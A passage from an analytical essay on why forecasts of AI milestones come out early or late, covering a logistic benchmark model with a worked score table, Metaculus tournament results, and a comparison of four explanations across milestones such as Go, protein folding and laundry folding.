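For specific tasks, forecasters seem to fall about halfway between always naming the same number of years and keeping their predicted dates fixed. Between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, the median change was a delay of three years. Respondents who always named the same number of years would have moved every date six years later, while respondents who had learned nothing new but accounted for the time that had passed would have left the dates unchanged.

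### Steady progress that looks sudden

Another habit is to judge progress by the scores so far without working out where they are heading. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and assumed that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

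The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. α determines how steeply scores rise on a given benchmark, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the capability of the best models grew roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units per year.

Suppose a benchmark has α = 4 and the best model starts one unit below its difficulty. With steady growth of 0.55 units per year, the scores would be as follows.

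| Year | *C* − *D* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2% |
| 1 | −0.45 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 93% |

A forecaster who saw the first two scores and added another 12 points would predict 26% for the second year, when the result would be 60%. The forecast would be far too low even though the test had no flaw and the model's underlying progress had not sped up. This could account for part of the surprise on MATH, although Minerva's developers also used new methods. The same reasoning applies to Go, where the trend in playing strength pointed to a much earlier date than Coulom or Levy predicted.

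Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They also built their scale from benchmarks, so widespread contamination would inflate it. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate performance at real work. He compared the extrapolated length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time with internal company data. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Messier tasks may explain much of that difference, which would be consistent with the feedback explanation. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend can predict the benchmark well and still expect models to do the work it is supposed to represent far too early.

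In the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, with no overall bias across all the questions. This also counts against any theory that forecasters are generally too cautious. It fits the easy-benchmark explanation better than most other forecasting records do, and it fits the feedback explanation too, because developers can aim directly at a benchmark score. However, some of the questions were poor measures of AI's abilities. One of the computing questions was about a list of supercomputers that mostly run simulations, and the number of new papers in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

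Outdated forecasts also add error, as in Metaculus's median for the Riemann hypothesis, which included entries that people hadn't updated. They can't be the main cause of that miss, because the superforecasters' new forecasts in autumn 2026 were wrong too. They may explain more of the poker result, where some respondents apparently hadn't noticed that the milestone had already been reached.

### Where the explanations disagree

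The table shows whether each of the four explanations fits the early and the late milestones. "Fits" means that someone who accepted the explanation would have expected forecasts to be wrong in that direction.

| Milestone | Outcome | Easier task | Effort and computing | Clear feedback | Forecasting habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | 30 years after Simon's date | Does not fit | Fits: early computers were too slow | Partly: programs could not yet learn well from results | Unclear |
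| Beating top Go professionals | Early | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits: most experts ignored the trend |
| Accurate protein structures | Early | Fits | Fits, mainly through the team | Fits | Partly: the trend covered some of the gain |
| Olympiad gold | Early | Partly: a general-purpose model also won | Fits: there had been little earlier investment | Partly: no program could check the written proofs | Partly: later forecasts were better |
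| Riemann hypothesis | Early | Undecided | Partly: people had tried for 167 years | Fits | Partly: new forecasts also missed |
| Matching the best StarCraft II players | Late | Does not fit | Partly: DeepMind stopped before a final match | Does not fit | Unclear |
| Beating the best Angry Birds players | Late | Does not fit | Fits: no large laboratory is known to have tried | Fits: practice was slow | Unclear |
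| Folding laundry at a shop employee's speed | Late | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits | Fits: the date kept moving back |

Effort and feedback are the best explanations because they can account for late arrivals as well as early ones. Their effects are hard to separate in these cases because companies prefer to invest in problems where they can measure success.

A useful milestone would attract heavy investment but offer poor feedback. One candidate is an AI agent that, without human help, regularly writes AI research papers good enough for expert reviewers to accept. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with better models, so the first rejections can serve as a baseline.

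The effort explanation predicts that agents will pass fairly soon, because AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research. The feedback explanation predicts a long delay, because no program can decide whether a research question was worth asking. If the easier-task explanation is right, agents may pass by combining known methods competently while still failing to choose good research directions. If acceptance rates were already rising and forecasters ignored the trend, that forecasting habit alone would make their median date too late.

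Mathematics could help test whether feedback or effort better explains the early arrivals. Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, at 3-to-1 odds, that by early 2030 no AI would be able to autonomously and repeatedly write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* for about $100,000 each. Journal editors also care whether a theorem is interesting, but a proof checker can at least confirm that it is true. If feedback matters most, AI should reach Litt's standard well before it can satisfy reviewers of open-ended AI research. If it does both at about the same time, and there is still no automatic way to score the research, effort would be the better explanation.
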